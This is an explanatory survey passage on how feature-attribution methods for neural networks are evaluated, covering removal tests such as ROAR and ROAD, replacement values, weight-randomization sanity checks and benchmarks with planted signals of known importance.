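On three large photograph datasets, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random order under ROAR, and mostly did worse. Averaging an explanation over 15 noisy copies of the image didn't help. Squaring the values before averaging them (SmoothGrad-Squared), or taking their variance (VarGrad), helped a lot.

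LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM weren't in that comparison. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) later applied ROAR to some of these methods on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Grad-CAM was among the best methods tested. With integrated gradients and DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, accuracy didn't drop until 70% of the pixels had been removed.

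The main objection to ROAR is that it explains one model and tests another. *GANMEX* (2020) describes the result as more an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset than of whether it explains the original model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too.

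That argument is much weaker when accuracy doesn't drop. Suppose A and B always occur together and the original model uses only A. A faithful explanation ranks A first. When the evaluator removes A and retrains, the new model learns to use B. Accuracy stays the same, so the faithful explanation fails the test. Hooker and colleagues recommend testing several levels of removal, because accuracy should fall sharply once the last redundant feature is gone. This can show that A and B are redundant, but not which of them the original model used.

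ROAR also takes a lot of computation. Testing 18 variants of explanation methods required creating 540 altered datasets and training five networks for each variant at each level of removal.

### When the shape of the hole reveals the class

Retraining can also make the test misleading. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) imagine a network that classifies whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good explanation marks the object, and ROAR covers it with a flat colour. The retrained network can then learn to predict "left" whenever the covered patch is on the left. Its accuracy stays high, so the explanation scores badly even though it marked the right pixels.

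The positions of the pixels an explanation method selects can themselves reveal an image's class. In one experiment, a network was trained only on masks, which show which pixels were selected but not what was in them. On CIFAR-10, the masks from one method were enough for almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for the full images.

Rong and colleagues describe the leak in terms of mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the altered image. Then

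$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x').$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the class information in the shape of the mask. The third offsets the second, but it is zero if the mask can be recovered from the altered image, as it can when the fill is a recognisable colour. The left side then includes all of the class information in the mask's shape.

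Their alternative, ROAD (Remove and Debias), makes the hole hard to see. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j}=\tfrac16\big(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}\big)+\tfrac1{12}\big(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours}\big).$$

When a removed feature's neighbours are missing too, the software solves their equations together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't detect the averaging.

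Rong and colleagues ranked eight explanation methods by removing either the most or the least important pixels first. When they filled the removed pixels with a fixed colour, the two rankings were unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.01 with retraining and 0.01 without it. With ROAD's fill, the correlations rose to 0.61 and 0.58. Retraining also no longer made much difference (rankings with and without it had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94), so ROAD leaves it out and evaluates one explanation method in 33 seconds instead of more than an hour.

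This is good evidence that the fill colour caused much of the disagreement, but weaker evidence that ROAD's rankings are right, since two tests can agree and both be wrong. The two removal orders can also legitimately disagree, as they do when A and B are redundant, and Rong and colleagues acknowledge that perfect agreement may not be desirable. ROAD is also limited to images, as *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out, because ROAD relies on neighbouring pixels being similar, whereas neighbouring columns in a table usually aren't.

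ROAR and ROAD also favour smooth maps. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred attribution maps before testing them. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model, but it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81.

That isn't conclusive by itself, because blurring can average out noise, and a less noisy ranking may be closer to the truth even though it contains no new information. In a more convincing experiment, they removed half of each image in a set of bird photographs, either as scattered random pixels or as one random rectangle. Neither choice depends on the model, but retrained networks reached 71% accuracy with the scattered pixels missing and only 28% with the rectangle missing. A network can do without scattered pixels because their neighbours hold much the same information, but a large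 rectangle may cover the whole bird.

Grad-CAM's coarse grid always produces smooth maps, which probably makes it look better than it is in these tests. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* raises this possibility and reports that a competing method did about as well as Grad-CAM once its map was smoothed. The same bias may have helped SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which Hooker and colleagues noticed tend to remove whole objects.

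### Fine-tuning one copy of the model

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) also adapts the model to missing input, but it does so by training a copy a little further on images with random parts removed. Because these masks don't depend on any explanation, they can't reveal the class, and the same copy can be used to test every explanation method.

The test then removes only a random part of the features that an explanation selected, and never more than the copy met in training. If an input has $n$ features, the explanation selects $s$ of them, and training removed at most a fraction $\beta$ of the input, the test removes this fraction of the selected features:

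$$\alpha=\min\!\left(\alpha_0,\ \frac{\beta n}{s}\right),$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the fraction the evaluator would otherwise have chosen. Suppose that an image has 1,000 pixels, $\beta$ is 0.1 and the explanation selects 400. An evaluator who wanted to remove half of those would take out 200, but the limit reduces this to 100.

To check the method, Zheng and colleagues mixed increasing amounts of random noise into an explanation. A sound test should rank the cleaner versions above the noisier ones. The table shows how tests that removed the important pixels ranked versions of Grad-CAM maps. A perfect ranking gives −1, and an exactly reversed one +1.

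| Test | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | 0.81 | −0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Partial removal without fine-tuning | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | −0.60 | −1.00 |

On CIFAR-100, plain removal and ROAR mostly ranked the noisier maps as better. F-Fidelity's ranking was roughly correct there and exactly correct on Tiny-ImageNet. When the unimportant pixels were removed instead, all four tests ranked the Grad-CAM maps in the correct order.

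For text, simply removing words already ranked the versions almost perfectly, on both film reviews and yes-or-no questions. Zheng and colleagues conclude that language models may handle missing words better than image models handle missing pixels, and they recommend simpler tests for models that stay accurate when parts of the input are missing.

F-Fidelity still tests a modified copy of the model, though one much closer to the original than ROAR's. The check with added noise is also fairly easy to pass, because a test can tell a good map from a spoiled one without being able to rank two good methods. And because F-Fidelity limits how much it removes, it may miss features that can substitute for each other. In the three-feature model, removing A or B but never both wouldn't lower the score at all.

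### Painting in something plausible

Another approach is to make the altered image look natural without changing the model being explained. Inpainting does this by using a generative model to fill the gap with content that fits the surroundings.

Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, object that an image can look natural to people and still be out-of-distribution for the model. The model's confidence doesn't reliably show whether it is, and they cite a classifier of handwritten digits that was 91% confident about an image of pure noise. They propose multiplying the model's probability by an estimate, between 0 and 1, of how well the altered image fits the training data. The original image gets 1 and a completely greyed-out one gets 0. But this lowers the result for an out-of-distribution image instead of giving that image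 less weight. A low product can still mean either that the model lost information or that the image was out-of-distribution.

Inpainting can also fail by filling the gap so realistically that it restores the removed feature. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) considers a network that tells huskies from wolves by whether there is snow in the background. A faithful explanation marks the snow. When the evaluator removes it, the inpainting model, given a dog in a winter landscape, paints more snow, so the score hardly changes and the explanation looks wrong. If the evaluator removes the dog instead, the inpainting may add even more snow.

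If two features, A and B, are always equal and the model uses only A, a perfect inpainter restores A exactly from B, so the score never changes. Better generative models won't solve this problem, because inpainting measures what a feature adds to the information in the rest of the input. That can be nothing even for a feature the model depends on entirely.

### Leaving patches out of a transformer

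Some models don't need a replacement value. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and passes information between tokens in a step called attention. It can run on whichever tokens remain after patches are removed, whereas a convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels.

Jain and colleagues dropped the tokens of the missing patches. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) describes the alternative, attention masking. The evaluator sets the raw attention values for the missing patches to a large negative number before the network turns them into weights. The weights for those patches become practically zero, so no information flows from them.

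In Jain and colleagues' experiments, a small vision transformer often kept its prediction when large parts of the image were missing. When the prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one. LIME's explanations of this transformer also did clearly better than random ones in the removal test, which had not distinguished the two on ResNet-50. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives further examples of partly masked images that transformers classify correctly and ResNet-50 gets wrong.

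A partial image can still fall outside a transformer's training distribution if the model was trained only on complete images. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* therefore recommends training the model with random patches missing, or fine-tuning it that way afterwards. Jain and colleagues found that such training made little difference to their transformer but changed ResNet-50's behaviour considerably.

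Comparing a transformer with ResNet-50 changes the network and the way of removing patches at the same time. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, kept the network the same and changed only the replacement. Their transformer sorted breast MRI scans into "no lesion", "benign" and "malignant". They tested seven explanation methods on 116 scans, with three fill values and attention masking. These are some of the deletion areas (lower is better):

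| Order of removal | Black | White | Scan's darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Gradient attention rollout combines attention weights and gradients across the network's layers. HiResCAM is a version of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients.

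With black masking, Grad-CAM scored 0.347 and a random order scored 0.355, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals. With attention masking, the scores were clearly different, at 0.336 and 0.512. The gap widened almost entirely because covering patches in a random order did far less damage when the patches were no longer black.

The black fill was ten standard deviations below the average intensity, darker than anything in the test scans. Poolpol and colleagues average over the three classes, so a network that ignored the scan and always gave the same three probabilities would score about 0.333 on this measure. All the black-masking results are close to 0.333. A few black patches, wherever they were, seem to have been enough to stop the network's predictions from depending on the scan.

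In tests by Poolpol and colleagues, the choice of replacement most affected how far the methods scored above chance. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout were the best two under all four replacements, and the differences between them were well within the margin of error. For the choice of replacement, these results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that the ranking of methods depends strongly on how the test is set up.

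The classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans. Poolpol and colleagues rightly reply that an explanation should be faithful to a model however accurate the model is. But an inaccurate network may also be more easily disrupted by strange patches, so black masking could affect a more accurate one less. A wide gap between Grad-CAM and a random order doesn't prove that attention masking gives the right ranking, because nobody knows the right ranking for this network.

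### Different replacements, different winners

Picard and colleagues tested how much the choice of replacement matters. They computed deletion scores for over 15 attribution methods on more than 2,000 ImageNet images, using a ResNet-50 and 11 replacement values, including noise, single colours, local averages, shuffled pixels and versions that keep part of the image's frequency content. The ranking of the methods changed considerably from one replacement to another, so a researcher could choose a replacement that makes a favoured method look good.

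The insertion rankings were much more stable. At each step, Picard and colleagues measured how far the altered image was from its nearest neighbour in the training data, as represented inside the network. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, while 80% of the deletion score came from images that were mostly in-distribution. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement values, so it rewards methods that get the network out of this out-of-distribution state in a few steps. Its stable ranking may mostly reflect that ability. Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to fix the instability, but this didn't make the rankings stable.

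Picard and colleagues also prove that the problem occurs even in linear models. For example, a linear model with weights (3, 1) gives the input (1, 5) a score of 3 × 1 + 1 × 5 = 8. Setting the first feature to zero changes the score by 3, and setting the second to zero changes it by 5, so the second feature ranks higher. If random noise of size $\xi$ is added to each feature instead, the score changes by $3\xi$ through the first feature and by $\xi$ through the second, so the first feature ranks higher.

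| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Methods that give this order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change when set to zero | 3 | 5 | Occlusion, integrated gradients, RISE |
| Change from noise of size $\xi$ | $3\xi$ | $\xi$ | Plain gradient, SmoothGrad |

Picard and colleagues state their result for noise between 0 and 1 in terms of the lowest deletion score. But positive noise raises this model's output, so the result holds for the size of the change in output, not for how fast the output falls. With that correction, the proof explains why zeroing features and adding noise favoured different methods in Han and colleagues' life-expectancy network.

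### Whether a neutral replacement exists

A neutral replacement would have to remove a feature's information and leave an input that the model can handle normally. Picard and colleagues found that the standard replacements that removed more information, as measured by the fall in the network's logits, also pushed the images further out of distribution. When they filled an entire image with each replacement, the network still confidently predicted some class for most of them, so an image that looks empty to a person may still carry information for the network.

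They therefore construct a replacement for each network by searching for an image that makes all the values entering the network's last layer zero, so that the output depends only on that layer's constants. These images balanced the two requirements better than the standard replacements did. They look very different from one network to another, which suggests that no single image is empty for all networks.

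Even this replacement is only partly neutral. The search may not find the best image, and an image that produces zeros as a whole may not do so when a piece of it fills the removed part of a dog photo.

The three-feature model avoids the problem because each of its features is ordinarily either present or absent. Patches of a photograph and columns in a table have no absent state. Unlike a word in a text, a loan applicant's income can't be absent, since even zero is a value, so a lender has to choose another applicant to compare with.

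Attention masking comes closest to real removal, but it only works for transformers, and its results still depend on how the network handles partial images. For other models, the test partly measures the effect of the replacement. Setting a feature to zero suits an evaluator who wants to know what happens at zero, and adding noise suits one interested in small changes. If the purpose of the test doesn't determine the replacement, an evaluator can try several and rely on the differences that appear with all of them. In the breast MRI study, Grad-CAM outperformed HiResCAM under all four replacements, but outperformed gradient attention rollout under only some of them.

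## Whether an explanation changes when the model is randomized

Removal tests change the input, so they need something to put in the gap. Randomization tests avoid this problem because they leave the input alone and change the model. The evaluator replaces some or all of a network's learned weights with random numbers, explains the same input again, and compares the two explanations. The argument for doing this has three premises:

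1. Whatever a network learned in training is in its weights.
2. Replacing the weights with random numbers destroys what the network learned.
3. An explanation that describes what the network learned has to change once that is gone.

An explanation that stays the same when the weights are randomized therefore doesn't describe what the network learned. But an explanation can change with the weights and still be wrong. For example, a program that used the weights to seed a random number generator, then returned the random output as a map, would produce a completely different map for every new set of weights.

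### Random weights and shuffled labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomized a network's weights in three ways. They randomized all the weights at once, they randomized progressively more of the network from the output layer towards the input (cascading or top-down randomization), and they randomized a single layer while keeping the others intact, to see which layers an explanation depends on. Their main network was Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, which they randomized in 17 steps. They also used a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, each trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on small pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

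In their other test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of them, although it did no better than chance on new images. An explanation that looks the same for this network as for one trained on the true labels can't describe how the images relate to the labels.

Adebayo and colleagues compared maps by rank correlation, with and without the signs of the values. For ImageNet they added two measures designed for images: the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small windows, and a correlation of histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which compares the directions of edges. When they compared a gradient map with a map of random noise, all four measures were close to zero.

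Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed in both tests, and Adebayo and colleagues count them as passing. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU during the backward pass, failed. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, also failed. Their maps stayed the same however many layers were randomized. Guided backpropagation maps for a network that estimates children's age from bone X-rays were virtually indistinguishable whether the weights were trained or random. When a network was trained on shuffled labels, the guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still marked most of a digit as positive evidence.

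These maps also closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which finds sharp transitions in an image without using any model. A crisp outline of a bird may therefore reflect only the photograph and not how the model classified it.

Grad-CAM passed less clearly than this summary suggests. On Inception v3, its maps after randomization were about as similar to the originals, measured by SSIM, as the maps from the two methods that failed.

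The result for integrated gradients depended on whether the signs were kept. The outline of the bird survived several steps of randomization, and the correlation between absolute values stayed high, but the correlation between signed values fell to zero almost immediately. The background of an MNIST digit is identical to a black reference, so integrated gradients are zero there whatever the weights are, and the digit's shape stays visible. Sundararajan and Taly replied that the method passes if the signs are kept. They have a good point, because a pixel that switches from evidence for a class to evidence against it has changed its meaning, though a reader who sees only absolute values would miss the switch.

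### When both networks depend on the same pixels

Two different models can have the same correct attribution. For example, the three-feature model has the same Shapley values as a model that adds up its features. In such cases, an unchanged explanation does not indicate a fault, so the third premise does not always hold.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that this may have happened to guided backpropagation. An MNIST image contains nothing but a digit, so a random network that responds to the image responds to the digit. A faithful map would therefore highlight the digit for both the trained and the random network. Many ImageNet photographs likewise show one centred object. The task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the evaluator uses for the test.

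They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should depend on different pixels from a random one:

- They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. Both were 99% accurate.
- They put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only the espresso's group of classes determined the label. A ResNet18 reached about 77% accuracy.

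Guided backpropagation's maps for the trained networks now looked clearly different from those for random ones. In the espresso example, the random network's map covered both photographs, while the trained network's covered only the espresso. Plain gradients did equally well, so the test gave no reason to prefer either method.

The evidence here is a set of example maps without similarity scores, but one clear change is enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model. The bone X-ray maps still can't show whether the network had learned anything, even if the trained and random networks both responded to the same bones.

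The result depends on the network as well as the task. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) took 15 detections from each of three object-detection networks and rated by eye how much the maps changed when the model was randomized. Guided backpropagation and integrated gradients got the same rating on two of the networks, but guided backpropagation did much worse on the third, Faster R-CNN. Guided backpropagation changes the gradient only at ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0, one of the networks where the methods tied, has none, so there it works like the plain gradient.

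Plain gradients don't always pass easily, either. In *Signal or noise?*, a study of a network that detects atrial fibrillation in electrocardiograms, most methods' correlations fell to nearly zero as the weights were randomized. The correlations for plain gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation fell more slowly and never quite as far.

### What top-down randomization leaves intact

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, attack the premise that randomization destroys what the network learned. Until the last step of a top-down test, some of the lower layers still have their trained weights. Write the network as

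$$f(x,\theta_R)=g\big(\phi(x),\theta_R\big),$$

where $\phi$ is the intact lower part and $\theta_R$ are the random weights above it. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a pixel, then $f$ can't respond to it either, whatever $\theta_R$ is. A faithful explanation has to give that pixel zero before and after randomization. In their example with VGG-16, features such as the surface of a lake stayed unimportant with five different sets of random weights.

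Strong activations in the lower part also tend to keep their influence. Suppose that every activation in one group is at least $K$ times as large as any in another, and that a neuron adds them up with random weights drawn from a bell curve around zero. If the strong group's total is positive, the probability that the weak group's total exceeds it is at most

$$\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\frac{K}{\gamma},\qquad \gamma=\sqrt{\frac{\text{number of weak activations}}{\text{number of strong activations}}}.$$

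For groups of equal size and $K=10$, this is about 3%. So the regions that most strongly activated the trained layers will usually still dominate the output of a partly random network, and a faithful map will still highlight them.

Some networks have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. Randomizing one layer of a ResNet-34 left its logits strongly correlated with the original ones. The explanation barely changed, and a larger change would have made it less faithful because the model's outputs were still similar.

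This objection is strongest when only a few layers are random. It is weaker for the bone X-ray result, where every weight was random, although even a random network's output depends on the image and the architecture.

### Noise passes easily

Binder and colleagues' other objection concerns how evaluators measure change. For two maps $A$ and $B$, SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2},$$

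where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances within a window, $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is close to zero and the test records a large change. Gradients in deep ReLU networks look a lot like noise. Their good results may therefore come partly from noise that has little to do with the prediction.

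In a removal test, Binder and colleagues found nearly the opposite ranking. Using three networks, they replaced the 30 highest-ranked patches in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than plain gradients and integrated gradients, although guided backpropagation had done worse than both under randomization. The result shows that a large change under randomization is a poor guide to how well a map ranks the parts of an image. It doesn't establish that guided backpropagation is the more faithful method, because some of these researchers developed LRP and removal tests have their own problems with replacement values. Binder and colleagues conclude that evaluators should use the randomization test only to check whether randomization affects an explanation, not to rank methods by the size of the effect.

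Whether an explanation appears to change can depend on the similarity measure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized the last three layers of VGG-16 and compared maps from a method called SplitLRP. The rank correlation was about 1.00 and the HOG similarity about 0.99, indicating almost no change, but SSIM was only about 0.45 to 0.56. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a similar conflict for a map built into a vision transformer. After full randomization, the map's cosine similarity to the original was still 0.963, but the rank correlation was negative and the top 10% of patches overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Smooth maps with no negative values almost always have a high cosine similarity, so the rank measures are more believable here.

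### Two revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two fixes. Their "smooth" test adds noise to the input 50 times and averages the 50 explanations before comparing the trained network with the randomized one. It also randomizes from the bottom up, so that trained lower layers can't pass on their activations. Averaging removed much of the advantage that noise had given the gradient methods. Their SSIM rose strongly, while that of guided backpropagation hardly changed. The widest gap between any two methods shrank only a little, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

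The "efficient" test doesn't compare the maps with each other at all. It sorts each map's values into bins, calculates the entropy $\xi$ of the resulting histogram, and reports the relative increase after randomizing the whole network:

$$\hat q=\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)},\qquad \xi(e)=-\sum_{i=1}^{B}p_i\log p_i.$$

Here $e$ and $\hat e$ are the explanations before and after randomization, and $p_i$ is the share of values in bin $i$ of $B$. The idea is that a random network's output is more disordered, so its explanation should be too. Random attributions are already disordered, so their disorder increases little. Under this test, guided backpropagation ranked above plain gradients, reversing the original result. But in some settings, random attributions still narrowly outranked Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP.

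Entropy also doesn't depend on where the values are. If randomization changed an attribution from (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.5, 0.5), the histogram would be identical and the score would be zero, even though the values for A and C had swapped. The efficient test therefore fixes the problem with noise, but it no longer tests whether the explanation changed, which is what made the original test attractive.

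Every method that Hedström and colleagues tested changed at least somewhat, so all of them, including guided backpropagation, passed as a yes-or-no test.

### Reading a fail and a pass

A failed randomization test is most convincing when the network's output has clearly changed but the explanation hasn't. *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* gives an example with LeGrad, an explanation method for vision transformers. Randomizing only the last block changed the predicted class for between a third and two thirds of the images, yet the maps' correlation with the originals stayed above 0.93. The maps changed once the randomization reached the other blocks. LeGrad's maps therefore depend on the model, but only weakly on the part of the network nearest to the decision.

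Passing this test is much weaker evidence than failing it. SHAP will almost always pass, because local accuracy forces its values to change whenever randomization changes the gap between the model's score and the average score. LIME fits its surrogate to the scores, so it will normally pass too, even when it misses a feature the model uses. In Garreau and von Luxburg's linear example, the kernel width that made LIME miss $x_2$ would do so whatever the slope of $x_2$. Randomizing the slopes would change the other coefficients, so LIME would pass while still missing $x_2$. Sarpong and Commey call both of Adebayo and colleagues' tests necessary but not sufficient.

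Dembinsky and colleagues list a useful reverse test alongside weight randomization. The evaluator alters the model without changing its behaviour, and any change in the explanation counts against the method. The random number generator would fail this test, although it passes the original one perfectly.

 
Medical researchers now use weight randomization to audit individual networks. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, tested integrated gradients this way on three networks trained on VinDr-CXR, a public collection of X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes around abnormal findings. These are the correlations between the maps before and after randomization:

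| Network | Correlation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.512 | Marginal fail |
| ConvNeXtV2-Tiny | 0.263 | Pass |
| Swin-B, fine-tuned with LoRA | −0.164 | Pass |

Since 0.512 was a marginal fail, the threshold for passing must be just below it. The argument for the test gives no reason to choose that number, and a slightly stricter or looser threshold could change a verdict. The cattle study has a more meaningful benchmark, the correlation between maps of two different images. Still, the same explanation method gave very different results on the three networks, so a hospital can't rely on a pass obtained with another network.

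Swin-B had the lowest correlation, but its maps could still mislead a reviewer. In 51.4% of the cases where it missed a finding, the map still highlighted the abnormal region, which Zain and colleagues classed as an "attentive" miss. Such a map may be faithful, since a network can use the right region and still draw the wrong conclusion. The randomization test can't determine whether the network used that region, because it shows only that the map depends on the weights.

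## Tests on models whose reasons are known

Randomization can show that an explanation depends on a network's weights, but not that it identifies the right features. To check that, an evaluator has to know the right features before running the explanation method. In known-answer tests, the evaluator uses a model simple enough to read, plants a signal in the training data that a network must learn in order to do well, or sets a network's weights by hand. These tests don't need a replacement value to score an explanation, but the evaluator has to be right about what the model does, which is hard to establish for networks trained on planted signals.

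### LIME on models simple enough to read

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME this way when they introduced it. They trained classifiers to tell positive from negative reviews of books and DVDs, using 1,600 reviews of each product type for training and 400 for testing. One kind of classifier was a sparse logistic regression, which adds up weights for a small number of words, and the other was a decision tree, which checks for one word after another. Neither used more than 10 words for any review, so the researchers could see which words a correct explanation should include. They had LIME pick 10 words for each test review and measured recall, the share of the classifier's words that LIME also picked. Average recall was above 90% for both kinds of classifier on both books and DVDs.

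A greedy method, which kept deleting the word that contributed most until the prediction changed, did badly on the decision trees because removing one word at a time often had no effect. Occlusion gives A and B scores of zero in the three-feature model for the same reason. LIME removes many words at once, so it can find words that change the prediction only when they are removed together.

Recall is lenient, though. If a tree uses three words and LIME picks those three plus seven others, recall is 100%. Recall also ignores the size and sign of the values. LIME gives the same explanation for two trees that implement the three-feature model but check A and B in opposite orders. If LIME is allowed to pick three features, its recall is perfect for both, even though its list includes a feature that the tree being explained didn't use.

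Success on these classifiers may not carry over to deep networks. Both classifiers took the presence or absence of words as their input, which is also how LIME describes a text. A deep network may respond to word order, or to a texture inside an image patch, and no list of words or patches can express that. LIME's linear surrogate was also close to the right form for the logistic regression, whose logit is a weighted sum. Finally, a ten-word explanation had room for every word the classifiers used, whereas an image network may rely slightly on each of thousands of pixels.

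Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) compared five explanation methods on XAI-Bench, a benchmark of artificial data with known right answers. The explanations got worse as the number of features grew, especially LIME's. Correlation between features affected their quality more than the choice of method did. The 90% recall is good evidence that LIME's sampling and fitting work when its assumptions roughly hold, but it doesn't show how far LIME can be trusted when they fail.

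### Planting a signal in the data

Nobody can read a large model's reasons directly from the model, so evaluators control what it can learn. Ribeiro and colleagues also did this by adding 10 meaningless features to the review data. Each feature appeared in 10% of the examples of one class and 20% of the other in the training and validation data, but in 10% of both in the test data, so a model that relied on it would do worse on the test data. They trained pairs of random forests whose accuracy was within 0.1% on the validation data but at least 5% apart on the test data. A program then discounted the predictions that depended on any meaningless features the explanations had revealed, and chose the forest with fewer discounted predictions. It picked the better forest more often with LIME's explanations than with the greedy method's.

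In planted-signal tests on images, researchers often conclude that the network uses the planted signal because the signal predicts the label perfectly and the network is accurate. But if something else in the image also predicts the label, the network may be using that instead. In that case, the benchmark marks an explanation that gives the planted signal zero importance as wrong, even though it is right.

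Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found this weakness in an earlier dataset of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the animal. Its creators had assumed that a network trained on it would use only the background, but one such network was accurate with the background alone, with the animal alone and with both. Zhou and colleagues make a similar objection to *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), which compares attributions between pairs of models and pairs of inputs and reports that some methods tend to credit unimportant features. A network that classifies backgrounds could ignore an object planted in the foreground, however well that object predicts the label.

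### Making every other signal useless

Zhou and colleagues remove the link between the original image and its label. They start with photographs of two bird species, keep each label with probability $r$, and flip it otherwise. With $r=0.5$ the labels are random, so the birds no longer predict them. They then choose one of the two labels and alter every photograph that now has it, so that only the alteration predicts the label. They add a watermark, blur the edges, dim the centre, or shift the colours or add noise in a vertical stripe.

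A classifier that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most $p^*=\max(r,1-r)$. On $N$ test images, the probability that it reaches an accuracy of $p$ or more by luck is at most

$$\sum_{n=\lfloor pN\rfloor}^{N}\binom{N}{n}(p^*)^n(1-p^*)^{N-n}.$$

With 200 test images and random labels, the chance of reaching 95% is about $10^{-44}$. A network that does so is using the alteration.

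The score for an explanation is the share of importance that falls in the region $R$ where the alteration can appear:

$$\text{share}=\frac{\sum_{i\in R}|\phi_i|}{\sum_{i}|\phi_i|}.$$

Zhou and colleagues also apply this to unaltered photographs, because a network can use the absence of a watermark as evidence for the other class. A benchmark that gives credit for importance only where a signal is present would penalize an explanation that correctly highlights the place where the watermark would have been.

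They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks this way, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy. On these they tested the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. None of the five consistently put nearly all the importance in the right region. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of the importance in regions that covered 40% of the image. A random map would place about 40% there. Results varied a lot with the type of alteration. The methods often found a watermark when it was present but missed the significance of its absence. LIME, for example, covers patches of the image, which can easily hide a watermark but will hardly ever create one.

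The methods also mostly failed to follow changes in the networks. As a network's accuracy rose during training, it must have been relying more on the alteration, but the share rose clearly and consistently only for SHAP with watermarks. SHAP also gave more importance to larger, more visible watermarks, although developers are most likely to need help finding the faint ones.

The argument from accuracy still has a gap, even with random labels, because accuracy depends only on which class gets the higher score, while an attribution explains the score itself. A network might add 3 to its score for a watermark and 1 for brown feathers, and predict the first class whenever the total is above 2. Photographs with a watermark would score 3 or 4, and the others 0 or 1. The network would always be right, and the feathers would change its score but never its decision. For a brown bird with a watermark,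 a faithful attribution would put 75% of the importance on the watermark, not 100%. Some of the 31 points that SHAP did not give the watermark could therefore be correct. Zhou and colleagues could check this by swapping the bird, keeping the watermark, and measuring how much the score changes.

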